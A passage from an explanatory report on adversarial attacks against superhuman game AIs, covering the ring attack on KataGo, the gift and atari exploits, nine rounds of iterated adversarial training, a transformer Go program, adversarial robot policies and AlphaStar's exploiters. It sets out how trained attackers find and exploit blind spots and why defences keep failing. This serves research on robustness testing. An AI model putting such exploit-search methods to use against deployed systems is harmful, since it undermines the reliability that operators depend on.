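| 1 million | not tested | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | not tested | 72% of 50 games |

With only 50 games, the true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable against a search that takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The sample games in FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* include six wins at this setting, by roughly 90 to 168 points. The objection about scoring doesn't apply to these wins, because the attacker captured the stones on the board, so the result doesn't depend on the players agreeing that they are dead.

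More search does help KataGo. Wang and colleagues tested ten positions in which KataGo with 1,600 visits had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. But training against longer searches also taught the attacker to set deeper traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 when an earlier attacker played KataGo with 1,600 visits. In five positions from games KataGo lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

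### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, who created KataGo, offers an explanation in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, and Wu suggests that it counts a group's liberties by passing a running total from each stone to the next. In a line of stones with six liberties, the total correctly reaches six at the far end. If the ends join, the total can go around again and reach twelve, which makes a ring in urgent danger look safe.

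To support this explanation, Wu edited positions to break the ring while keeping the small group inside it surrounded, and KataGo's error disappeared. Wu estimates that large rings matter in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the network would gain little from learning a more complicated way of counting. He is more than 70% confident in the general explanation, though not in every detail.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the problem inside the network. They compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. The score and the best move stayed almost the same, but KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The network processes a board in about 40 layers, each producing many channels, or maps of numbers covering the board. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels changed across the whole board when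 the ring was broken. Altering a stone in a position where the ring was already broken caused no such change.

These channels clearly respond to rings, but the experiment doesn't show that they cause the error. It compared only a handful of positions and did not change the channels to see whether KataGo would then evaluate a ring correctly. The error may also start before layer 26, because a later version of KataGo trained on ring positions began to differ noticeably from the original around layer 21.

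### Other Go programs and a human player

The second attacker also won some games against programs it had never played in training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), both at settings where the best human players would almost never win. Its search still used KataGo's network to predict these programs' moves, so many of the predictions must have been wrong.

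Wu tried Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo on ring positions by hand, and both misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did. The attacker's low win rates against them therefore don't mean that they evaluate rings better. An experienced Go player, commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, attributes the low win rates to the attacker relying too much on KataGo's habits. Until the trap is complete, the attacker is losing and needs its opponent not to interfere. A different program may spoil the trap by accident when several moves look equally good and it chooses a different one than KataGo would.

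Kellin Pelrine, a member of Wang's team, used the strategy more flexibly. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places him one level below the top amateur ranking. After studying the attacker's games, he played without computer help. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on a popular Go server. In the other game, he captured the ring but lost on points. He also beat the same program after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top human player would almost certainly win. Against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits he won six of nine games, and he beat both Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits.

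Pelrine's wins show that the weakness is general enough for a person to learn to exploit, and doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. But although KataGo had been public for years, Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used the ring strategy before their attacker found it.

FAR AI's *Vision transformer* reports that Sai, Golaxy and FineArt are vulnerable too. All of them use convolutional networks, as Wu's explanation would predict. But the ring attack also worked on a transformer-based program that FAR AI built, so convolution can't be the whole explanation.

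### One strategy per run

The second attacker beats the original KataGo as well as the patched one, so the ring weakness was already there when Wang and colleagues trained the first attacker. Their training run didn't find it. After only 20 days of computation, the first attacker was winning nearly every game by passing early, so another exploit could hardly have raised its win rate.

The attacker's initial weights also affect which exploit it finds. In a separate run against the patched program, Wang and colleagues started from the weights of an early version of KataGo instead of random ones. This attacker could already play some Go, and it found a third exploit. The attacker sets up a standoff where whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The patch forbids KataGo to pass, so KataGo has to break the standoff and lose. The exploit fails against the original program,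 so this run found a weakness in the patch rather than in KataGo's network.

A new strategy can replace an old one even within a single training run. About 40% of the way through its training, the second attacker was winning by luring KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, usually not a ring. KataGo often filled one of the group's last two liberties itself. This method worked against KataGo without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. The attacker soon switched to rings, and only saved versions of its network preserve the earlier method. A quality-diversity archive could have kept both methods, although they may share a cause, since each depends on KataGo misjudging whether a large group is safe.

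The researchers nearly missed the ring exploit, and without it the patched KataGo would have looked robust. One of them recalls in the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that the team considered cancelling the second run because the attacker was making so little progress. They let the run continue because some processors were idle, and a few days later the attacker began to win.

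Another participant in that discussion argues that such a search should return a list of distinct exploits, perhaps by training a varied population of attackers or rewarding new strategies. With the existing method, a tester has to identify each exploit, block it and run the search again. Blocking early passes took one hand-written rule, but no equally simple rule would make KataGo detect when a ring is in danger.

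## Whether repeated attacks on a defended KataGo find different weaknesses

No simple rule would make KataGo detect when a ring is in danger, but more training might. Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against each of three defences to the ring attack, and all three defences failed. Of the 15 new attackers, 14 relied on rings and one exploited an unrelated mistake. KataGo may have few kinds of weakness, or the search may have found mostly rings because 13 of the 15 started out as ring attackers.

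Tseng and colleagues used Wang and colleagues' training method, except that each attacker started as a copy of an earlier attacker instead of with random weights, and then trained against the new target. Every attacker searched with 600 visits in the tests. The compute shares below include all the compute used to train an attacker, including the training of the earlier attacker it was copied from.

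### Training on hand-made ring positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written ring positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of rings. The original attacker stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of its games against a May 2023 KataGo network at 4,096 visits.

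Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's December 2023 network, which had trained on ring positions for a year and needed only about 64 visits to play better than any human. They trained Wang and colleagues' latest attacker further, using 13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 65% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 27% when KataGo used 65,536. Its rings nearly always surround the same shape, which Go players call a double cut. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the attacker had to settle on a narrow strategy because KataGo's extra training had left fewer ways to win.

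In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the double-cut attacker to the training games. By May, that attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker against the May 2024 network. This one builds a larger, oblong ring, and it won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its total training compute was 9% of KataGo's, but most of that came from earlier training that it built on. The new training took 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.7% of KataGo's training compute.

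The large-ring attacker also beat the December 2023 network, which it had never played in training. At 65,536 visits it won 35% of those games, more than the double-cut attacker, which had trained for 1,098 days against that network and others from the preceding months. The December network was therefore already vulnerable to large rings, but the double-cut attacker's long training run had not revealed this.

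### The gift attack

The gift attacker, the only one that did not use rings, relies on superko, a rule that forbids any move recreating an earlier board position. It sets up a place where KataGo needlessly adds a stone, which lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo could normally capture one stone back, but here superko forbids it because the capture would recreate an earlier position. The attacker uses its next turn to save a group that should have died.

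*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes a typical game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered the attacker two stones at move 206, when the gift was still harmless, and repeated the offer several times. A gift at move 344 revived one of the attacker's groups, and another at move 366 decided the game.

The gift attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, with 6% of KataGo's compute. Its win rate falls sharply when KataGo searches more than about 1,000 visits. David Wu, KataGo's creator, explains in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* that the mistake is only two or three moves deep, so a longer search usually finds it. A ring, by contrast, can be doomed many moves before its capture.

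Wu also found that the network's raw predictions in these positions don't change with the superko rule. This is surprising because the network's input marks the moves that superko forbids. Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised. Superko almost never affects the right move, and similar shapes occur fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes the gift harmless.

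KataGo's developer also added gift positions to the training games, and the gift attacker then lost all 200 of its games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. The ring defences failed against newly trained attackers, but Tseng and colleagues did not train a new gift attacker against the May 2024 network.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer could add positions only after someone had found a new attack. Tseng and colleagues automated the cycle. They began with the 2022 KataGo network and the original ring attacker, and repeated two steps nine times:

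1. Train the defender until its win rate against the latest attacker stops rising. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that attacker and the rest against itself, which preserves its general strength.
2. Freeze the defender and train the attacker against it, until the attacker wins most games at a chosen number of visits or uses up its compute budget.

Each defender soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it trained on, and could also beat the earlier attackers. But it seldom reached 100%, and further attacks kept succeeding. The final attacker won 59% of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, with 26% of the defender's compute. The defence also somewhat reduced playing strength. At 4,096 visits each, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defender, although both are far stronger than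 any human.

All nine attackers used rings, but the rings changed from round to round. In round 2 the attacker's group inside the ring was very large. In rounds 4 to 6 the attacker marked out its own territory and let the defender invade it, and the invasion cut off a group that became the inside of the ring. In round 9 the inside was a diamond of four stones.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had never played the earlier defenders. One, the atari attacker, leaves many of its own stones in atari, where the opponent could capture them on the next move. It gets the defender to form a ring held together by bamboo joints, which are pairs of stones facing each other across a gap. A bamboo joint is normally a strong connection, because if the attacker plays in the gap, the defender can still connect there. The atari attacker waits until the ring has hardly any liberties left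 and then threatens to split a joint. The defender connects, which fills a liberty, and the attacker captures the whole ring.

The atari attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, with 5% of the defender's compute. The other attacker stalls by passing for its first few moves, then builds a fairly conventional ring. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096, with 9% of the defender's compute. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, nobody is sure what the passing accomplishes.

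These attackers search slightly more than their targets at 512 visits, but this doesn't explain their wins, because the gift, atari and stalling attackers still won between 13% and 29% of their games without any search.

### A transformer in place of convolution

Wu suggested that convolutional networks miscount the liberties of a ring. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program entirely by self-play, using a vision transformer, which lacks KataGo's convolutional layers. The program needs about 65,536 visits to play better than the best humans, so it is much weaker than KataGo at the same number of visits.

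FAR AI reports that the original ring attacker, without any new training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program at 512 visits. After more training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The attacker's whole training took 4.7 times as much compute as the transformer's, and the additional training alone took 73% as much. These ratios are high partly because the transformer had trained only briefly.

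A position that Tseng and colleagues built by hand on an 11 × 11 board shows that the ring itself causes the error. Black is winning, but the transformer program with 512 visits estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which is about right. They also trained a small convolutional network in the same way as the transformer. Both networks became vulnerable to rings early in training and stayed vulnerable as they grew stronger, which fits the suspicion that self-play causes the weakness.

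Ju and colleagues reported better results for a network with both kinds of layer, but those results came from 24 existing games by the original attacker. They did not train a new attacker against the mixed network. KataGo's own defence also looked successful until someone trained a new attacker against it.

### Sorting the exploits

| Attacker | Target | Started as | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-cut | KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attacker | Ring around a nearly fixed shape |
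| Large-ring | KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attacker | Large, oblong ring |
| Nine iterated attackers | Defenders from rounds 1 to 9 | Ring attacker | Rings with varied insides |
| Stalling | Final defender | Ring attacker | Early passes, then a ring |
| Transformer attacker | Transformer program | Ring attacker | Ring on a crowded board |
| Atari | Final defender | Early, non-ring attacker | Ring with bamboo joints |
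| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | Early, non-ring attacker | Gift of two stones and an illegal recapture |

A person would see two weaknesses in this table. A player can counter the large-ring attacker, the final iterated attacker and the transformer attacker in the same way, by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is in danger. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur would do this virtually every time, and that someone who can beat one of the iterated attackers can almost certainly beat them all. A player can counter the gift attack by not offering the gift. The project's front page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists two qualitatively new strategies, but the paper classes only the gift attack as non-cyclic, and Wu agrees that the atari attack is still a ring attack.

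There are many more weaknesses if a weakness is defined as whatever one repair removes. Training against one kind of ring repeatedly made the defenders safe against that kind but left them vulnerable to others. Wu argues that these kinds really are different for the network. Rings vary in size, in the liberties of every group involved, and in whether the stones inside are alive or dead, and these properties can combine in a vast number of ways. Ordinary fights between large groups vary just as much, but self-play gives the network many of those to learn from and few rings.

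Exploits can also be compared by which other targets each attacker can beat. The final iterated attacker won 66% of its games at 256 visits against the December 2023 KataGo network, which it had never played. The atari attacker won 4% at the same setting, although both had trained against the same defender. The gift attacker won no games against the 2022 network or the transformer program, even when these used only four visits.

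This measure is misleading because an attacker has to lead its target into positions the target misjudges, as well as exploit the mistakes. It would make the atari attack look almost as separate from the final iterated attack as the gift attack does. When Wu gave older KataGo networks positions from the gift attacker's games, they misjudged those positions too, so they had the same weakness even though the attacker had learned to steer only one network towards it. Giving each network the same positions is therefore a better test of whether they share a weakness than having them play the same attacker.

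### What the starting checkpoint decided

Each attacker started from a checkpoint, a version of an earlier attacker saved during training. All 13 attackers that started from a ring attacker continued to use rings. The nine iterated attackers each started as a copy of the one before, so they are closer to one long training run than to nine independent searches.

To encourage variety, Tseng and colleagues started the gift and atari attackers from an early checkpoint of the original attacker. That checkpoint captured large groups but did not yet use rings. One run found the gift attack, but the other still ended with a ring, so the choice of checkpoint can't be the only reason that rings keep appearing.

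The atari run is still not an independent discovery of rings, because its play keeps some similarities to that of the early checkpoint, from which the original attacker also developed rings. The early checkpoint may therefore have been most of the way to a ring strategy. No attacker in the study started from random weights. Tseng and colleagues did train one that started as a copy of the 2022 KataGo network to attack that same network, but its win rate hadn't changed after 50 million training steps.

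An attacker's starting point may also affect how well its exploit works against more search. The gift and atari attackers, which started from the early checkpoint, become less effective at high visit counts, while the double-cut, large-ring and final iterated attackers do not. But the stalling attacker also became less effective, even though it started from a finished ring attacker. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training is heavily path-dependent and hard to predict.

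### Few weaknesses, or a search that finds few

The best evidence that KataGo has few kinds of weakness is that the atari attacker still used rings, even though its target had already trained against nine ring attackers. That training should have made rings one of the harder ways left to win, so if many other weaknesses had been easy to exploit, the attacker would probably have found one of them first.

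There is also good evidence that the search misses weaknesses. Once an attacker has an exploit that works, it gets no extra reward for finding a second. Wu expects each attacker to find one or two flaws more or less arbitrarily, settle on them, and miss the many others. The large-ring weakness supports this view, since it existed in the December 2023 network while another attacker was training against that network.

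The transformer program had another weakness, which its attacker did not use. Ryan Li, a professional player, beat the program after it misplayed a complicated opening called the Flying Dagger. He agreed to avoid that opening in the rematch and lost. To exploit this weakness, an attacker would have to build an early lead and then play well for the rest of the game. The trained attackers can't do that, so the method favours mistakes that lose a huge number of points at once.

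A standard estimate from statistics shows how little the 15 attackers settle. Good–Turing estimation predicts the chance that the next draw from a population will be of a new kind:

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of draws and $n_1$ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. With 14 ring attackers and one gift attacker, the estimate is 1/15 (about 7%), which suggests that few kinds remain. But the formula assumes independent draws. If we count only the two runs from the early checkpoint, each kind has appeared once, and the estimate is 2/2 (100%).

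Many independent runs against one target would better show how often attacks find different weaknesses. The atari attacker needed about 500 days on one V100, including its inherited training, to win 60% of its games at 256 visits. Twenty such runs, each starting from different random weights, would take about 10,000 V100-days, or a quarter of the compute used to train the May 2024 network. If 19 of them ended in rings, the first reading would look much stronger.

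Another test, which would take fewer resources, is to count capturing a ring as a loss for the attacker. Tseng and colleagues could do this because they already identify the captured ring in each game to map where rings form. They made a similar change while training the gift attacker. At one point, 59% of its training games were reaching the move limit because the attacker had learned to drag them out. Scoring those games as losses cut the share to 22%, and a heavier penalty cut it to zero. If attackers that couldn't win with rings kept failing, that would suggest that the method can find few other weaknesses. If they kept finding new tricks like the gift, the option of using rings must have kept earlier attackers from finding them.

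### Whether a larger collection of attacks would be enough

Tseng and colleagues are somewhat hopeful because KataGo needs little compute to learn to resist any fixed attack. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might defend it fully. The obstacle is the compute needed to find those attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 V100 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train the defenders.

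The ratio somewhat overstates the compute used to find the attacks that the defenders learned from. No defender trained against the final attacker, and excluding the 1,005 days used to train that attacker lowers the ratio to about 15 to 1. Tseng and colleagues also think they could have saved 420 days in round 4 with a better schedule of opponents. Even with both adjustments, finding attacks would take far more compute than training the defenders.

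A collection of attacks can be large enough to protect KataGo only if training on some rings also protects against many others, or if finding attacks takes much less compute than it does now. Wu lists about ten properties in which rings differ. If each had only two possible values, there would be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ kinds of ring. An iterated attacker took about 570 days of compute on average. At that rate, finding an attack for every kind would take roughly 14 times as much compute as KataGo's training up to May 2024.

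There are signs of such generalisation. After KataGo began training on double-cut positions, the double-cut attacker's win rate fell faster than the original attacker's had after the first ring positions were added. But the large-ring attacker succeeded soon afterwards. Tseng and colleagues therefore also suggest faster attack algorithms, training with a population of opponents, and defences that keep updating KataGo while an attacker is learning.

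### KataGo's defence today

No published study appears to have trained a new attacker against a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. KataGo's public training notes announce a much larger network in April 2026 and don't mention ring positions. The defence may still be in use, since the notes didn't mention it when it began in 2022 either. The ratings on the same site come only from games between KataGo networks, so a higher rating is weak evidence that a network handles rings better.

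KataGo's May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list experimental software for training transformers but no new defence. An optional feature from October 2025 addresses blind spots when a user is analysing a game. If the user plays ahead until KataGo finds a move it had missed, KataGo can use the discovery when the user steps back to an earlier position. This helps someone who already suspects a mistake, but it wouldn't help KataGo detect a new trap during a game. KataGo has since released transformer networks, but AI Sensei's announcement of them doesn't mention testing them on rings. Given Tseng and colleagues' result, the new design alone is no reason to expect these networks to be safe.

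No one appears to have run a quality-diversity search against KataGo. Samvelyan argues that MADRID, unlike the trained attacks on Go programs, works with any kind of agent, but applies it only to football. For Go, Wu's list of properties could define the cells of an archive, with one cell for large rings around living groups, another for small rings around dead ones, and so on. Such an archive would show how much of the ring weakness each repair removes. It would also need a cell for wins without a ring, or it would discard discoveries like the gift attack.

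## Why opponents that beat superhuman players often play badly

The ring attacker wins 97% of its games against KataGo but plays like a beginner against people. Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice level. A member of the team who was new to Go beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and found the attacker that wins by passing early even easier to beat.

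These results may slightly understate the attackers' strength, because their search predicted people's moves with KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better prediction would have helped much, since the attackers also did badly against some other versions of KataGo.

There are several explanations for such bad play. Most of them allow an exploit to look bad without requiring it.

### Robots that win by lying down

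The same pattern had already appeared in simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked policies that control human-like bodies in two-player games. Other researchers had trained these policies by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

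The new blocker never stands up. It lies on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without the two ever touching. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing its information about the blocker's position with a fixed value, typical of the start of a game. The blockers then had the following win rates:

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner is blinded |
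|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Trained against this runner | 86% | 1% |

Blinding the runner makes it worse against an ordinary blocker, as expected, but almost immune to the new blocker that lies on the ground. The new blocker therefore wins through what the runner sees, not by getting in its way. Only one trained runner was available for this game, but blinding had a similar, though less clear-cut, effect in the other games.

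In a sumo game, a robot that falls over loses, so the attacker couldn't lie down and instead learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena. One of its three targets fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the attackers won 62% and 45% of their games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents won. The attack was also much less effective against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because a four-legged attacker has fewer joint positions with which to confuse its target, but four-legged robots are also harder to topple.

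### Nothing rewards good play

Gleave and colleagues rewarded their attackers only for winning, at the end of each game. A blocker that could win by lying on the ground therefore got no extra reward for learning to walk. Likewise, the attackers trained against KataGo got no extra reward for learning moves that would beat other opponents.

This explains why training doesn't remove bad play, but not why the play is bad in the first place. A poker attacker with the same kind of reward can still play well, because its best response to a player who always calls is what any good poker player would do.

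### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

In self-play, both sides try to win, so positions that arise only from bad play are rare. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why KataGo misjudged the games it lost by passing early. Near the end of those games, KataGo's prediction of the final score was typically off by about 220 points, while that of the attacker's much smaller network was off by about 2. So a network can learn to judge such positions if it trains on them.

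However, unfamiliar play alone is often not enough to win. Gleave and colleagues also tested a robot that moved at random and one that did not move. Both won less than 1% of games in sumo and against the runner. They won 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts, but even a motionless goalkeeper wins when the kicker misses. The random opponents caused almost as much unusual activity in the targets' networks as the trained attackers did, yet they rarely won.

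The results in Go are more mixed. An early KataGo network without search lost every game to an opponent that played random moves. The 2022 network, also without search, lost 45% of its games as Black to an opponent that played random moves as close to the edge of the board as possible. But these crude opponents had little success once KataGo searched with four visits, or once Wang and colleagues had patched it against early passing. Random play could expose the passing mistake without the planning needed to exploit rings.

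If rare positions are the cause, exploits should look unusual. Most unusual play is bad because most possible moves are bad, but some of it is good. TiZero's defenders fail against an attacker who simply walks with the ball, and a professional beat Tseng and colleagues' transformer program after the program misplayed a complicated opening.

### Skill is not a single ladder

If skill were a ladder, anyone who beat KataGo would also beat everyone that KataGo beats. The following table gives an idealised version of the actual results, with 1 for a win by the player in the row and −1 for a loss:

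| | KataGo | Professional | Amateur | Ring attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Professional | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Amateur | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ring attacker | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

KataGo beats the professional, the professional beats the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, as in rock-paper-scissors.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that such cycles are common among mediocre players and rare among the best. They compare a game to a spinning top, where height stands for skill and width for the amount of non-transitivity at each skill level. The spinning top is narrow at its upper end, where the best strategies are, and at its lower end, where players lose on purpose.

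"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In the proof, each player fills 180 points on one half of the board. The order of those moves can encode an identification number, because there are $180!$ possible orders, which is more than $2^{1000}$. After reading each other's numbers, the players look up the winner in a fixed table, and the loser resigns. The table can make strategy 2 beat strategy 1, strategy 3 beat strategy 2, and so on, until strategy 1 beats the last one. Nobody plays Go like this, so the proof doesn't show that training runs into long cycles.

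To study more normal play, Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 agents for each of several small games, including Go on a 3 × 3 board. The agents were tree-search programs with different amounts of search and different random seeds, and some were designed to lose. Non-transitivity was greatest among agents of medium strength and decreased towards the strongest. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in real-world data from xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

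Wang and colleagues point out that, under this account, a program as strong as KataGo should have mostly transitive results, but they found otherwise. The disagreement probably comes from the choice of agents. None of the tree-search programs had been trained to beat one particular opponent, so the sample contained nothing like the ring attacker.

The measure that Czarnecki and colleagues use would detect such an attacker. It finds a Nash equilibrium among all the players and puts those that the equilibrium uses into the first cluster. It then removes them and repeats the process with the rest. Larger clusters mean more non-transitivity. In the table above, the equilibrium uses KataGo, the professional and the ring attacker one third of the time each. Against that mixture, the amateur scores

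$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$$

and therefore ends up in the second cluster, below an attacker that the amateur beats. Adding one novice-level attacker would make the upper end of the spinning top wider.

Non-transitivity makes it possible for a bad player to beat a very good one. But it doesn't imply that an exploit has to look bad, or explain why KataGo loses to this attacker and not to other novices.

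### The easiest exploit to learn

An attacker that starts with random weights has to learn every skill it uses and gains little from further learning once it wins nearly every game, so it is likely to settle on an exploit that requires little skill. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm may find a very weak strategy that still beats the opponents it trains against. In their simulations of learning, they always chose the weakest strategy that beat the current opponents on average, because they considered this closer to how reinforcement learning behaves.

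The order in which attackers found exploits supports this explanation. Learning to exploit early passing took less than a hundredth as much computation as learning to exploit rings, and Wang and colleagues' first attacker found only the passing trick. The robots are a similar case. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the blocker on the ground, which cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new blocker, which learned to lie flat and trip the runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had. The new blocker also beat the original runner, so tripping would have worked from the start, but the first search found a different exploit.

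This explanation is hard to test without assuming that whatever exploit the search found was the easiest to find. The ring attacker needed 14% as much computation as KataGo, so its exploit was not easy to find in absolute terms. Nobody has measured how much computation it would take to learn an exploit that involves good play throughout.

One way to test this is to start with an attacker that already plays well. Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker that began as a copy of KataGo, but its win rate had not changed after 50 million training steps. Exploits that involve good play may be rare, or this one run may have been too short or unlucky.

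If this explanation is right, attackers trained from scratch will usually play badly, but someone who already plays well might be able to learn the same exploit.

### Bad play as bait

Some of the ring attacker's bad moves may help it win. From the opening onwards, it plays mostly near the edges and lets KataGo dominate the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo then treats the centre as safe and ignores moves there that later help to surround the ring.

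The attacker's earlier method was to lure KataGo into building a large, vulnerable group, which meant giving up most of the board. As this method became effective against strong KataGo networks without search, the attacker's win rate against a much weaker early network fell. A Go expert on the team examined the games and concluded that the weak network had saved its group by accident. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners often do, and some of them protected the group.

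If this is right, the exploit has to look bad for most of the game, because the trap works only while KataGo is far ahead and so doesn't defend. The only evidence so far is one expert's interpretation of sample games. A tester could check it by taking positions with a ring in danger and changing the rest of the board to make the score close. If KataGo then defended the ring more often, its large lead would be part of the reason it normally doesn't.

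### When a strong player uses the exploit

The exploit doesn't require a weak player. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the ring strategy from the attacker's games. In one of his wins against KataGo with 100,000 visits, he placed a small group as bait for KataGo to surround, but otherwise his moves were ordinary good play. He created a position in which KataGo's best move was to complete the ring, and he also had to secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win him the game.

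Skill also makes the exploit more reliable. In four of ten sampled losses, the trained attacker could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let KataGo escape. This was sometimes because it predicted KataGo's moves without accounting for KataGo's search, but Wang and colleagues think its low general skill may also have contributed.

A strong player can also adapt to a new target. Pelrine beat Leela Zero even when it used 100,000 visits per move, while the trained attacker won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero when it used at most 40,000 visits.

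The exploit requires some moves that would be bad against a competent person, who would capture the bait and keep the surrounding stones safe. A strong player using the exploit can limit the bad play to those moves, but the trained attacker also plays badly elsewhere.

### Shin Jin-seo's match and Ke Jie's advice

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human Go player, beat KataGo two games to one with a head start of two extra stones in every game. Headlines such as PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* omit the head start. Shin also had more time to think. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

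Shin resigned the first game, on 17 July. According to 羊城晚报, he said afterwards that KataGo's unexpected third move had ruined his preparation. He won the second game, on 19 July, by 4.5 points. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the value of the two stones at about 17 points and says he protected that lead by choosing the Flying Dagger, a long opening sequence that fills much of the board early and leaves less room for a comeback. In the final game, on 21 July, he started 18.5 points ahead, avoided fights, built secure territory and won by 11.5 points, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports.

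By these figures, KataGo gained about 12 points on Shin in the second game and 7 in the third, so it outplayed him even in the games he won. His wins show how large a lead the best human needs to beat KataGo, and are not evidence of an exploitable weakness.

A month later, Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, recommended the opposite approach. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that he said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing the fool. He said researchers had used a very weak program to beat a strong one, and that people could do the same by playing chaotically until the strong program gradually lost, even if that program started with nine extra stones. He called this exploiting a bug rather than winning through real strength. 网易's *柯洁：人类能赢围棋AI了！靠的不是硬实力是强行扮弱智 装傻欺骗AI* (2026) reported the same claim a day earlier.

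Ke was probably describing the ring attack. The weak program matches Wang and colleagues' attacker, and Pelrine had beaten a KataGo-based program after giving it nine extra stones. Neither report mentions Ke using the method in a game himself. The method may no longer work as well on the strongest programs, because KataGo has trained on ring positions since late 2022.

Ke also said that he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug. This is plausible, because AlphaGo used convolutional networks and people have beaten several other programs that use them with ring attacks, but nobody has tested a ring attack on AlphaGo.

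His advice to play chaotically is misleading if taken literally. Pelrine's moves followed a careful plan, and opponents that played at random had little success once KataGo searched with even four visits.

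## Exploiter agents in StarCraft II training

The attackers that beat KataGo trained against a finished program. Developers can also train attackers alongside an agent, so that it learns to counter each weakness they find. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, an agent for the video game StarCraft II, and called the attackers exploiters. The exploiters made AlphaStar stronger, but human experts still beat it with some unusual strategies. Nobody appears to have published a list of the weaknesses that the exploiters found.

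In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies in real time. Each sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. Players choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg), each with its own units. Some units counter others, as in rock-paper-scissors, so non-transitivity is common. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar reached the highest league of human players with all three races and rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

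### Main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* announcement (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by trying to expose the player's flaws rather than trying to beat everyone else.

Vinyals and colleagues trained 12 agents together. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All of them started from networks trained to imitate human play in 971,000 recorded games. The system regularly saved frozen copies of the agents to serve as opponents. This collection, called the league, grew to almost 900 players in 44 days of training.

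| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Beat every opponent | Beat the main agents | Find a strategy that beats the whole league |
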